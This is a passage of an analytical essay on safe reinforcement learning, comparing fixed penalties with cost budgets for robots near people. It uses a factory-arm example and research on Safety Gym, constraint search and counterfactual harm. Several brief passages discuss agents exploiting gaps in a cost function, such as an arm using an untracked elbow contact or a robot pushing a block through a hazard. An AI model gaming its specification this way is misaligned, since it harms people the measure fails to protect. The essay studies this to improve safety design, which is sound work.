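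They then tried a version of Safety Gym's navigation task in which the episode ends as soon as the robot touches a hazard. They compared their automatic penalty with a standard algorithm, TRPO, and with two constrained algorithms that had a budget of 0. All three alternatives earned high rewards but hit hazards often. The automatic penalty greatly reduced these failures but earned lower rewards. The researchers repeated the comparison with the common budget of 25, but that version is a poor test of budgets, because an episode that ends at the first hazard can't have a cost above 1 and so can never exceed the budget.

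In the original task, the robot continues after touching a hazard, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The proof does not apply to this task. The automatic penalty still led to safer exploration than the alternatives, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

In all these experiments, somebody had already marked the unsafe states. The method calculates the penalty for entering one, but it can't find a hazard that nobody marked. It also treats every unsafe state as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest that designers could scale the penalty by severity, but then people would have to choose weights again.

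The automatic penalty also takes away the choice of how much harm to tolerate, because it aims for the lowest possible risk. If every contact counted as an unsafe state, the factory arm would have to work in the Slow way, however many parts that cost. This is how the three choices look under each method:

| Choice | Fixed penalty | Budget with a Lagrange multiplier | Automatic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
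| What counts as harm | Designer writes c | Designer writes c | Designer marks unsafe states |
| How much to tolerate | Follows from λ and the reward | Designer sets d | As little as possible |
| Weight on harm | Designer sets λ | Training adjusts λ | Software estimates it |

### How far the argument goes

The critics are right that a budget doesn't make c easier to write. But a designer with an adequate cost function still has to choose λ or d, and that choice can be difficult. Roy and colleagues' search for penalty weights failed with three requirements, even though their definitions of lava and low energy were fine. The critics don't address this difficulty, so their argument can't show that replacing λ with d is worthless.

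A separate cost signal may also make errors in the cost function c easier to find. Safety Gym reports a cost for each kind of hazard as well as a total, so a researcher can see that a robot avoids danger zones but keeps hitting vases. This is only a modest advantage for budgets, because a designer who uses a penalty can record the same figures.

An error in c need not do the same damage with a penalty as with a budget. Suppose the factory arm's contact sensor is faulty. The arm earns one point per part, and the table shows which way of working it would use under a penalty of 10 and under a budget of 1. The Elbow option is available only in the last row.

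| Fault in the sensor | Penalty of 10 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | Careful |
| Misses half of all contacts | Fast | Careful |
| Misses three quarters of all contacts | Fast | Fast |
| Adds one false contact per shift | Careful | Slow |
| Adds two false contacts per shift | Careful | None qualifies |
| Misses every contact with the elbow | Elbow | Elbow |

If the sensor records half of all contacts, a penalty of 10 works like a penalty of 5, and a budget of 1 works like a budget of 2. In this example, the weaker penalty changes the arm's behaviour but the looser budget doesn't. With other figures, the reverse could happen. False contacts lower every score by the same amount, so the penalty still selects Careful, but they count against the budget. With two false contacts per shift, even Slow exceeds the budget, and a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising without producing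 an acceptable policy.

Neither a penalty nor a budget helps when the sensor completely misses a harmful behaviour, as it does with Elbow. The critics' argument is strongest for such errors.

### Four points of disagreement

Both sides accept that somebody, or some learning method, has to supply the cost function. That leaves four points on which they disagree:

- Choosing the limit. Advocates say that people can judge a budget more easily than a penalty weight. Their best evidence concerns lava, joules and joint speeds, and a limit on injuries may be much harder to choose.
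- Writing the cost. A list of hazards may cover most of the ways in which a robot can hurt someone, or it may miss the ones that matter most.
- Gaming the cost. An agent has no incentive to push its measured cost below the budget, which could make it less likely than an agent with a penalty to exploit errors in c. It can still earn more reward by causing harm that c doesn't count.
- Learning from people. Human judgements could replace hand-written costs and perhaps budgets too. The critics' question would then be whether the errors disappear or turn up again in the judgements and in what the software learns from them.

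## Is a budget easier to choose than a penalty weight?

To limit a robot's unwanted behaviour, a designer has to choose a limit and then train the robot to stay within it. Most of the experimental evidence for budgets is about staying within a limit that somebody has already chosen.

### Hitting a known target

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints in deep learning generally, not just in robotics. They recommend them only for non-negotiable requirements, such as a phone's memory limit. In one experiment they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and required that at most half of its connections be active. They first tried a penalty on the share of active connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then tried weights in between, which left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, close enough to count as a success.

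Finding a penalty weight that met the target took seven complete training runs. The researchers report that a constrained method can reach the target in one run, and in their timing test a constrained run took less than 2% longer than a penalized one. For a robot that needs a day of training, the search would take a week, while the constrained method would take about a day. Each run did narrow the range of weights left to try, because a higher weight always left fewer connections active. Roy and colleagues found that such a search gets much harder with several requirements at once.

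In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort 400 points into two equal classes, and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried each of 20 values between 0 and 100 both as a penalty weight and as the step size of a Lagrange multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and about 54%, and the other six pushed it to about 75% or more. Of the 20 step sizes, 15 hit the target, and the other five were too small to reach it in time. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% under the penalty weight that came closest to it.

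Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a penalty between 1 and 2.15 that works. Their multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83. So the experiment shows that useful penalties are easy to miss, but it doesn't rule them out.

It also compares penalty weights with step sizes, but a designer who isn't choosing a penalty weight chooses the target, here 70%, rather than a step size. In both experiments the target was fixed before the search began, so neither tests whether people are good at picking one.

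### When no penalty weight works

Even a perfect search for a penalty weight sometimes fails. Ramirez and colleagues give a small mathematical example. A dial, x, turns from 0 to π/2. As it turns, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. The goal is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x within a limit. If that limit is 0.6, the best setting is about 0.64, where sin x is 0.6 and cos x is 0.8.

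The penalty version of the problem is to minimize

cos x + λ sin x

This equals 1 with the dial all the way down and λ with it all the way up. The curve bulges upwards in between, so the lowest point is always at an end. With a weight below 1, the lowest point is all the way up, which breaks the limit, and with a weight above 1 it is all the way down, which loses all the benefit. The Lagrange multiplier for the limit of 0.6 is 0.75, but using it as a fixed weight doesn't help, because the setting we want then scores 1.25, the worst score on the dial.

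An ordinary multiplier also fails here, because the dial swings back and forth or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues found the right setting for limits from 0.1 to 0.8 only after damping the updates in much the same way as Stooke and colleagues.

The factory arm can have the same problem. Suppose Careful makes 65 parts per shift instead of 80, and nothing else changes. The highest score in each column is in bold.

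| Way of working | Parts | Contacts | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | **84** | **60** | 52 |
| Careful | 65 | 1 | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Slow | 60 | 0 | 60 | **60** | **60** |

Careful beats Fast only if the penalty is above 35/3 (about 11.7) points per contact, and it beats Slow only if the penalty is below 5. No penalty meets both conditions, so none makes Careful the best choice. A budget of 1 contact does, as long as the arm has to work the same way on every shift.

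Whether this counts against penalties depends on what the designer wants. A designer who considers each contact as bad as losing a fixed number of parts has no reason to want Careful, because one of the other two is always better by that measure. The failure matters to a designer who has a limit in mind and wants the most productive way of working within it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to watch two areas with a base between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can stay in an area from one step to the next, but it can't stay at the base. The solution is for the robot to toss a coin at every step, to choose which area to visit when it is at the base and whether to stay or return when it is in an area.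 It then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

A weighted reward meant to produce this behaviour would pay 1 point per step at the base and some other amount in each area. If both areas pay less than 1, the robot returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time, so it can't spend a third of its time in each area. If one area pays more than 1 and more than the other area, the robot goes there and never leaves. If all three places pay exactly 1, every policy earns the same total, so the reward gives the robot no guidance.

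Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why this is likely to be common. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a deterministic best policy, but the best policy for a constrained problem often has to choose some actions at random. When it does, the right weights can at best make that policy tie with others that break the limits.

### What a budget on the average permits

The factory arm could also choose how to work at random each shift. If it works Fast on one shift in four and Slow on the other three, it makes (100 + 3 × 60)/4 = 70 parts per shift and touches the worker once per shift on average. Careful makes five fewer parts for the same average number of contacts. If the arm is allowed to mix in this way, the mixture is therefore the best choice under a budget of 1 on expected cost.

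A Lagrange multiplier produces the mixture automatically. With a step size of 1 and a start at 0, λ rises by 3 after each Fast shift until it reaches 12. The arm then switches to Slow, which is one contact under budget, so λ falls by 1 after each shift. At 9 the arm goes back to Fast, and λ returns to 12. (Fast and Slow tie at 10, but the pattern is the same whichever the arm picks.) The arm ends up repeating three Slow shifts and one Fast shift, and never works in the Careful way.

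This causes trouble when training ends, because the final policy is either Fast, at four times the budget, or Slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show more generally that an algorithm can stay within its limits on average while switching between policies, none of which is itself a solution. They propose training one policy that takes λ as an input, and continuing to update λ while the robot works. λ then keeps a running record of how far the robot has fallen short of its requirements. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs.

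In area monitoring, a good week can reasonably make up for a bad one. It is less clear that three shifts without a contact should allow four contacts on the next. If one person works only on the days when the arm runs Fast, that person gets all the contacts, and the budget is still met on average. A manager who wrote "one contact per shift" may well have meant a limit on each shift, not an average.

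Other kinds of limit can express that. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) treats several together: limits on average cost, on the probability that cost exceeds some level, on the average amount by which it exceeds that level, and on the worst case. The table applies them to the arm, with Careful at 65 parts, and assumes for simplicity that a given way of working causes the same number of contacts on every shift.

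| Limit on contacts | Most productive schedule | Parts per shift | Average contacts per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per shift on average | Fast 25%, Slow 75% | 70 | 1 |
| At most a 10% chance of more than 1 in a shift | Fast 10%, Careful 90% | 68.5 | 1.3 |
| Average excess over 1 of at most 0.15 | Fast 5%, Careful 95% | 66.75 | 1.15 |
| Never more than 1 in a shift | Careful 100% | 65 | 1 |
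| Never any | Slow 100% | 60 | 0 |

The 10% limit makes bad shifts rarer than the limit on the average does, but it allows more contacts overall. So a designer who has settled on "one contact" still has to choose which kind of limit to set.

The cap on expected cost at each time step, from Wachi and colleagues' list, also affects when contacts can happen. If a shift has 480 minutes and the cap is 1/480 of a contact per minute, the average still can't exceed one contact per shift, but the arm can't concentrate its contacts in the last hour. A stricter version requires the cost to stay below the cap at every step with probability 1. If any contact has a cost of 1, a cap below 1 bans contact. If the cost is the force of the contact, the cap limits how hard the robot may ever press.

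A small enough limit on the average number of unsafe steps can also serve as a limit on the probability of any occurring. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per shift therefore guarantees that the chance of any occurring in a shift is at most 1%. This bound is no help with a budget of 1, because it only limits the chance to 100%.

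Jiang and colleagues also show that a penalty can enforce these stricter limits if it applies only after the robot has exceeded a stated level. The robot has to track its total cost, and once that total passes the level, the robot loses λ points for every unit of cost, including the earlier ones. Suppose the level is one contact per shift. Careful incurs no penalty and scores 65, Slow scores 60, and Fast scores 100 − 4λ. Any λ above 8.75 now gives Careful the highest score, which no ordinary penalty could do. Doubling the points per part raises this threshold to 17.5, but the designer can pick a very large λ at the start without having to adjust it later.

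That narrows the dispute considerably. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, because such penalties keep the limit in the problem. The benefit to the designer comes from being able to state a level, and a penalty can include one. The designer still has to decide that the level is one contact.

### The same total, different harm

Even a strict limit on total cost may not account for how severe each violation is. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths of a simulated agent that incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a forbidden zone. The totals are similar, but the agent spends eight steps in a row in the zone on one path and never more than three in a row on the other. They argue that a long violation is generally more harmful than a few short ones. For a robot arm, a total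 cost of eight could mean eight brief touches or a hand trapped for eight time steps.

One paper proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. On its hardest test level, two algorithms had the same average cost per step over all of training, 0.11. In the worst tenth of cases from the last third of training, the longest unsafe run averaged 20% of the episode with one algorithm and 50% with the other. In a 50-step episode, that is 10 steps and 25 steps.

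The measure describes safety during training, and an algorithm that does worse on it can still be safer after training. In the final results, the algorithm with the longer runs had an average cost of 0.01, while the other had 8.28, well over the limit of 5. Duration is also only one part of severity, since a violent blow can be over in a single step. Still, a designer who chooses a budget for "unsafe steps" should know that the same number can cover very different injuries.

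### A limit that other people can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that budgets make developers more accountable. A stated limit is a true-or-false claim about the trained system, so other people can test it and object to it. Anyone who wants to relax the limit has to change the number openly, whereas a developer using a penalty can relax the requirement by lowering a weight, which looks like routine tuning.

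For the original factory arm, with Careful at 80 parts, lowering λ from 10 to 6 moves the arm from Careful to Fast and raises the worker's contacts from one per shift to four. An engineer could make that change to fix a slow production line without mentioning contacts. To get the same result under a budget, the engineer would have to replace "1 contact per shift" with "4 contacts per shift", and a safety manager reading the file would understand the change.

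I think the best argument for budgets where people are concerned is that outsiders can challenge the limit and compare it with the number of contacts measured. This holds even if the limit is hard to choose or badly chosen, but people outside the project need to be able to see the limit and whether it applies to the average or to every shift. A company that used a penalty could get some of the same benefit by publishing the number of contacts it measures, although outsiders would have no promised level to compare it with.

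Checking is also much harder for rare harms. An inspector can test a limit of one contact per shift in a few weeks. If the limit is instead one serious injury in 10,000 shifts, the inspector needs about 30,000 shifts without an injury to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. One arm working 500 shifts a year would take 60 years to complete them, so the company would have to rely on many identical robots, on simulation, or on a limit for something more frequent, such as contact.

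Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position. Three are practical: penalties are simple to use, they often give acceptable results, and constrained training can oscillate or diverge. The researchers reply that non-negotiable requirements justify the extra trouble. Another objection is that a system can meet its limit on the training data and exceed it in use, but penalties don't prevent this either.

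A penalty sometimes describes the problem better than a budget. Ramirez and colleagues accept this for preferences and for stand-in measures without a clear threshold, where they say a limit may draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem justifies. Contact with a worker could easily be such a case, since it stands in for injury and no clear threshold separates one contact in a shift from two. "Do not injure people" sounds much more like a requirement, but there may be no useful policy that meets an injury budget of 0.

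### Budgets set by what the robot can manage

The budgets researchers choose when testing constrained algorithms may have little to do with acceptable harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set different budgets for six simulated tasks according to each task's difficulty, which they describe as standard practice. Their paper is about learning constraints from human judgements, but for comparison they also trained robots with the true cost and a Lagrange multiplier. They then repeated the test with a budget of 20 for every task.

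In the first three tasks below, a robot has to move forward quickly, and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. In the others, a robot has to reach a place, push a box or press the right button, and each collision adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the rewards for the robots trained with the true cost.

| Task | Usual budget | Reward with usual budget | Reward with budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
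| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

The reward fell by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. The robots clearly did far less of their job, though Li and colleagues overstate these two drops when they describe the returns as near zero. They conclude that a single limit is uninformative because it is too loose for easy tasks and too tight for hard ones.

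Setting budgets this way is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it would be a strange way to protect people. The budget for Push is 75% higher than the budget for Goal, although a collision is no less painful when the robot is pushing a box. A company that chose its limits like this would allow the most collisions in the jobs its robots were worst at.

The three speed tasks show the opposite problem. Raising the budget from 5 to 20 increased the reward by only 0.6% to 7%, while the average cost roughly quadrupled to about 20, using up the larger budget. A designer who sets a generous budget to protect performance may therefore get a lot of unwanted behaviour for little extra reward.

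A budget doesn't need revising when the reward changes, but it does when the robot can avoid harm while giving up less output. A fixed penalty has an advantage in that case. With the original arm, Careful makes 80 parts with one contact. If engineers improve Slow until it makes 78 parts without any contacts, then under a penalty of 10, Slow scores 78 and Careful scores 70, so the arm switches to Slow and stops touching the worker. Under a budget of 1, an arm that works the same way every shift stays with Careful, touching the worker once to make two more parts. Somebody would have to notice the improvement and lower the budget.

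The effects of changing a budget can also be hard to predict. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano within various safety limits. In one test, four hands played a piece by Mussorgsky and incurred a cost whenever their motors' combined power exceeded a set threshold. The researchers tried budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 with two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, and trained each combination three times.

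With CPO, the two stricter budgets led to less accurate playing than the two looser ones, as one would expect, but with CUP, the loosest budget gave the least accurate playing. Both algorithms also finished above the strictest budget, 4.32. Ramirez and colleagues complain that the effect of a penalty weight is hard to predict, but in these results a budget's effect on performance was hard to predict too.

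The piano budgets are also hard to interpret. The cost adds up how far the power exceeds a reference level of 16 simulator units, as a fraction, so the budget of 14.4 isn't a number of events or a share of the time. Xu and colleagues set it at 2% of the number of steps in the piece. For costs that count violations, or the share of joints in violation, they use 5%. Another limit restricts the power in a thumb to represent an injured finger. They say they chose their thresholds as benchmark parameters and that these shouldn't be taken as medical advice.

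These benchmark numbers show that writing a budget down doesn't give it a meaning, but they don't show that a budget for a real robot has to be arbitrary. The limits on joint speed and energy use for walking robots already had a meaning before anyone wrote them down as budgets.

### Where a number for harm to people could come from

For contact with people, a designer could use the pressure and force limits in ISO 10218-2:2025. One way is to give a cost of 1 to any contact above the relevant limit and set the budget at 0. Another is to use force itself as the cost and cap it at every time step, which is closer to how a force limit works. Either way, the limit comes from outside the project and doesn't depend on how hard the job is.

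But a limit on force restricts how hard a robot may press, not how often. An arm that touches a worker 500 times a year meets the limit if each contact is gentle enough, so the designer still has to decide whether 500 contacts are acceptable. A budget of exactly 0 may also be difficult to train for. Kim and colleagues had to replace some of their zeros with small positive numbers, which are easier to accept for a robot bumping its own leg than for a robot crushing a finger.

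A designer could also start from an outcome that people already have views about, as OpenAI did with collision rates for cars. Suppose a factory will tolerate at most one bruise a year from an arm that works 500 shifts. If one contact in 1,000 causes a bruise, the budget should be 2 contacts per shift, since 500 × 2 / 1,000 = 1. If one in 100 does, the budget should be 0.2 contacts per shift. The factory can choose the tolerated number of bruises without any training runs, but it can't turn that number into a budget without knowing how often contact causes a bruise.

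Budgets seem to face a problem much like the one Ray and colleagues raise about penalties. Converting a limit on injuries into a limit on contacts requires an injury rate per contact, which the designer may not know. This gap is easier to fill, because the rate is a fact about robots and bodies that researchers can measure once and reuse, whereas the right penalty depends on the particular job. However, the rate also depends on how the robot moves. If training makes the arm touch people less often but harder, one bruise per 1,000 contacts may become one per 100, and the budget will then allow ten times as many bruises as intended.

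Penalty weights can sometimes come from outside sources too. If the reward is profit in dollars and the company knows what an average contact costs it in stoppages and sick leave, it can subtract that amount for each contact. The weight then has a meaning that doesn't depend on the job, but it reflects only the company's losses and leaves out the harm to the worker. To include that harm, someone would have to put a price on pain, which most people would probably find harder and more objectionable than choosing a maximum number of bruises.

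A budget seems easier to choose when people already have a standard for the thing it limits, as they do for lava, joint speeds and perhaps contact force. A budget for the number of times a robot may touch or bruise someone makes the question clearer, but people still have to decide what number is acceptable.

### Letting people try both

None of the experiments above asked one group of people to choose a penalty weight and another to choose a budget. Researchers picked grids of values and recorded how the algorithms behaved with each one. The results show what share of those values work, but not whether an engineer would have started with one that does.

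Studies of reward design suggest a way to test whether a budget is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote reward functions for a simulated agent that had to cross a grid, seeing the environments either one at a time or all together. The researchers measured how long people took and how well the resulting rewards performed, and asked how quick and easy the process felt. The study didn't include budgets, but the same measurements would work for them.

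One would also need to know what each person wanted. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences between sets of behaviour with those a reward function implies. It warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. It also cites a 2023 paper by Serena Booth and colleagues that lists overfitting and invalid task specifications among the perils of designing rewards by trial and error. Choosing a budget can take trial and error too, as Huang and colleagues' search for an energy budget shows.

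A direct test could use a robot like the factory arm. Each participant would first see several ways of working, with the number of parts and contacts for each, and say which they would allow and which they liked best. One group would then choose penalty weights for a new arm whose figures they hadn't seen, a second group would choose budgets, and a third would choose a limit together with a large penalty for exceeding it. All three would have the same cost function and the same number of training runs available. The researchers would record how many runs people used and whether the resulting arm was one they had said they would allow.

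Halfway through, the researchers should double the points per part for some participants, which ought to favour budgets, and make the safest way of working more productive for others, which ought to favour penalties. They should also run the test twice, once with a cost such as energy use and once with injuries. If the budget group did better only with energy, the advantage would come from familiar units and existing standards. If it did just as well with injuries, advocates of budgets would have the evidence about harm to people that they now lack.

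## Does a cost function capture harm to people?

A budget of one contact per shift protects a worker only to the extent that fewer contacts mean fewer injuries. Many researchers take their cost functions from the same few sets of simulated tasks instead of writing their own.

### What the benchmarks count

Safety Gym lists five kinds of thing for a robot to avoid. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive into, vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, and pillars are fixed obstacles. Buttons are a danger only when the robot presses the wrong one. Gremlins are moving objects.

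Ray and colleagues combined all of these into a single 0-or-1 cost in their experiments, so a robot can use its whole budget on whichever violation earns the most reward. With a budget of 25, bumping a gremlin for 25 steps is as acceptable as staying just inside the edge of a hazard for 25 steps.

The benchmark's designers also decided which objects add to the cost in each task. In the easier version of the Push task, the robot can hit the one pillar without adding to the cost, just as it can hit the vase in the easier Goal task. In the harder version of Push, hitting a pillar adds to the cost.

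*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this set of tasks. It kept the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins, and added speed limits and walls that the robot must not cross from the inside. *CRAX* (June 2026) sorts its costs into five kinds: hazard, velocity, height, contact and boundary. The contact cost applies when a walking robot puts down a foot it was supposed to keep off the floor, not when a robot touches a worker.

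None of the things to avoid is a person, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Cost | Listed in | What adds to it | Nearest danger to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | All three | Entering a marked area | Coming too close to someone |
| Solid obstacle | All three | Touching it | Bumping into someone who is standing still |
| Gremlin | Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium | Touching a moving object | Colliding with someone who is walking |
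| Vase | Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium | Touching or moving it | Breaking someone's property |
| Speed | Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX | Moving too fast | Hitting someone hard |
| Boundary | Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX | Leaving the permitted area | Entering a space reserved for people |
| Height | CRAX | Rising above a set height | None obvious |
| Foot contact | CRAX | Putting down a restricted foot | None obvious |

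The gremlin in Safety Gym is the object most like a person, because the robot has to keep out of its way. It appears in only six of the 18 tasks with costs, and the robot cannot injure it.

The speed limits in CRAX have even less to do with people, because they are based on how fast each simulated body moves when nothing restrains it. At the easiest level, the limit is 1.41 metres per second for a humanoid and 3.21 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. The hardest level halves both. A limit meant to protect someone in the robot's path would be based on the harm an impact would cause them.

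These choices are reasonable for comparing algorithms. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. A good result on these tasks shows that an algorithm can keep a count low, but gives little evidence about whether a low count keeps people safe.

### Harms outside the count

A 0-or-1 cost ignores severity. CRAX grades some of its costs, so that in a round hazard zone the cost at each step is proportional to

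max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)

This cost is 0 at the edge of the zone and half its maximum when the robot is halfway in. So a cost function can represent degrees of danger, but the designer still has to choose a sensible scale, because a robot halfway to a worker at the centre of the zone hasn't done half the harm of hitting them.

Most of these costs also ignore harm that the robot does through objects. In the Push task in CRAX, the robot pushes a block towards a goal, and only the robot's own contact with hazards has a cost. The block passes through hazards, so if a hazard stood for a person, the robot could push the block through that person without incurring a cost, as long as its own body stayed clear. A cost based on contact sensors on a factory arm's joints would likewise miss the arm swinging a metal sheet into someone.

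Some injuries develop too slowly for a cost function to count them when they happen. Suppose a robot arm always parks where a worker has to twist around it to reach the parts bin. After a year the worker has a bad back, but the injury didn't happen during any one shift. A designer who knows that twisting causes back injuries can count the twisting instead. Fear is harder to count. An arm that repeatedly sweeps past someone's head at a permitted distance may frighten them badly, and the robot can't detect that fear from its joint angles.

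In the tasks of reaching a goal or pushing a box, a robot that stands still and clear of every hazard incurs no cost, whatever else happens nearby. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The benchmark costs relate only to the prohibition on injuring people.

Designers could add terms for several of these harms. But even a cost function that includes the right hazard may not keep a robot away from it.

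### Searching for a better cost

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained Safety Gym robots with a budget of 0. They used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and also CPO, which builds the limit into each policy update. Neither algorithm eliminated violations, even after training had settled. With a budget of 0.5, the average cost did fall to 0.5.

At first, He and colleagues tried setting the budget below zero. With a budget of −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost a lot of reward. Negative budgets made no difference to PPO with a multiplier. The researchers then wrote three alternative cost functions by hand, all based on the distance to the nearest hazard, because the original, like the indicator costs that Marchesini and colleagues criticize, gives no warning before a violation.

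| Cost at each step | CPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Distance by which the robot got closer, or 0 if it moved away | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| The same, but negative if it moved away | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| 1 if it didn't move away, otherwise 0 | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |

Without discounting, the second version's costs over an episode add up to the robot's starting distance from a hazard minus its final distance. A robot could therefore drive through several hazards and still have a total cost of 0, as long as it finished as far from a hazard as it began.

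Since no hand-written cost worked well with both algorithms, He and colleagues had software search for one. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers. It read the robot's hazard sensors and produced an extra cost, never negative, which the software added to the original one. The search went as follows:

1. Generate 50 candidates at random.
2. Train a robot with each candidate under both algorithms, which takes 100 training runs.
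3. Keep the five candidates that lead to the fewest violations, as measured by the original cost. If more than five lead to none, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Make new candidates by adding random noise to the survivors' numbers or rescaling them, and repeat from step 2.

The winning function eliminated violations with both algorithms in the task used for the search, and in three other combinations of task and obstacle. It also worked for a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, PPO reached zero violations, but CPO never learned to do the task, with or without the extra cost. The robots generally earned less reward than with the original cost alone.

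The function found by search penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, much like a safety margin. Widening the margin by hand to three times its size also eliminated violations, but it reduced reward more than the searched function did. The searched function depends on features of Safety Gym, and other algorithms might need a more cautious one.

The robots were trained to keep the combined cost within a budget of 0. Neither algorithm achieved this, although the original cost, which was the one people cared about, did fall to 0. This complicates the case for budgets, because an outsider who read "budget: 0" in the training file could not have reliably inferred the robot's behaviour without also knowing the original cost.

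He and colleagues conclude that designing a cost function has the same problems as designing a reward function. That supports the critics, but a cost function both defines what counts as a violation and steers training away from violations. The search improved only the steering. The software scored every candidate by the original cost, so it could not have detected that the original cost left out an object such as a vase. Still, the definition stayed fixed and readable while the software tried hundreds of ways to enforce it.

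### Harm as a comparison

A cost function normally depends on the current state and action, but whether a robot has harmed someone can depend on facts that appear in neither.

One such fact is how things stood before the robot started. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked with planning programs, which choose a whole sequence of actions before they act. They proposed a constraint called "dont-disturb". If C is a condition to protect, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, after every action j,

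if C was true at the start, C is still true after action j

Under the "dont-disturb" constraint, the program must not create new violations, but it isn't responsible for those it finds. If it is told to keep a person's files private, it need not protect a file that anybody could already read. Similarly, a robot is responsible for a fire exit it blocked but not for one that somebody else blocked earlier, even though the two may look identical. A weaker constraint, "restore", lets the program disturb things as long as it puts them back, for example by closing drawers it opened. Direct orders override "restore" but not "dont-disturb".

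A cost function can handle this if the designer stores the starting conditions as part of the state, which takes extra work but stays within the usual mathematics. The problem is harder when the world changes by itself. Weld and Etzioni could attribute any new damage to the program because they assumed that it has complete information and is the only cause of change, but neither assumption holds around people.

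Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
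|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

A cost of 1 per death gives both treatments an expected cost of 0.2 per patient. Any budget on deaths therefore allows both or rules out both, although only the second treatment kills people who would have lived.

Richens and colleagues define the harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, as

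h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is a default action chosen for comparison, and y* is an outcome it might have led to. P is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened, U measures how well off the person is, and the sum runs over all possible y*. Because of the max, only outcomes where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

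Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given Treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. The same distinction matters for a robot that steadies elderly people as they walk, because a count of falls combines those the robot caused with those it failed to prevent.

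One could try to repair the cost function by assigning a higher cost to deaths after Treatment 2, but this works only while Treatment 2 is the treatment that kills patients. Suppose the manufacturer fixes Treatment 2, and a production fault gives Treatment 1 the old effects of Treatment 2. Survival rates are the same as before, but the cost function now favours Treatment 1, which kills patients.

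Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it is the average of some number calculated from the action, the circumstances and the outcome, and they list cost functions as an example. An objective is strictly harmful if maximizing it can lead to an action when another would leave the person at least as well off on average and cause less expected harm. Their theorem considers the default action and two others, and assumes that the best outcome of any one of these actions is better than the worst outcome of any other. Then, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change.

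The proof also assumes a single decision, no hidden common causes and a default that somebody has chosen. It shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely it is. The theorem applies to objectives that a system maximizes, such as a reward with a fixed penalty, r − λc. It doesn't directly cover budgets, because a Lagrange multiplier would settle on a new λ after the change. Even so, the two treatments would count the same against a budget on deaths.

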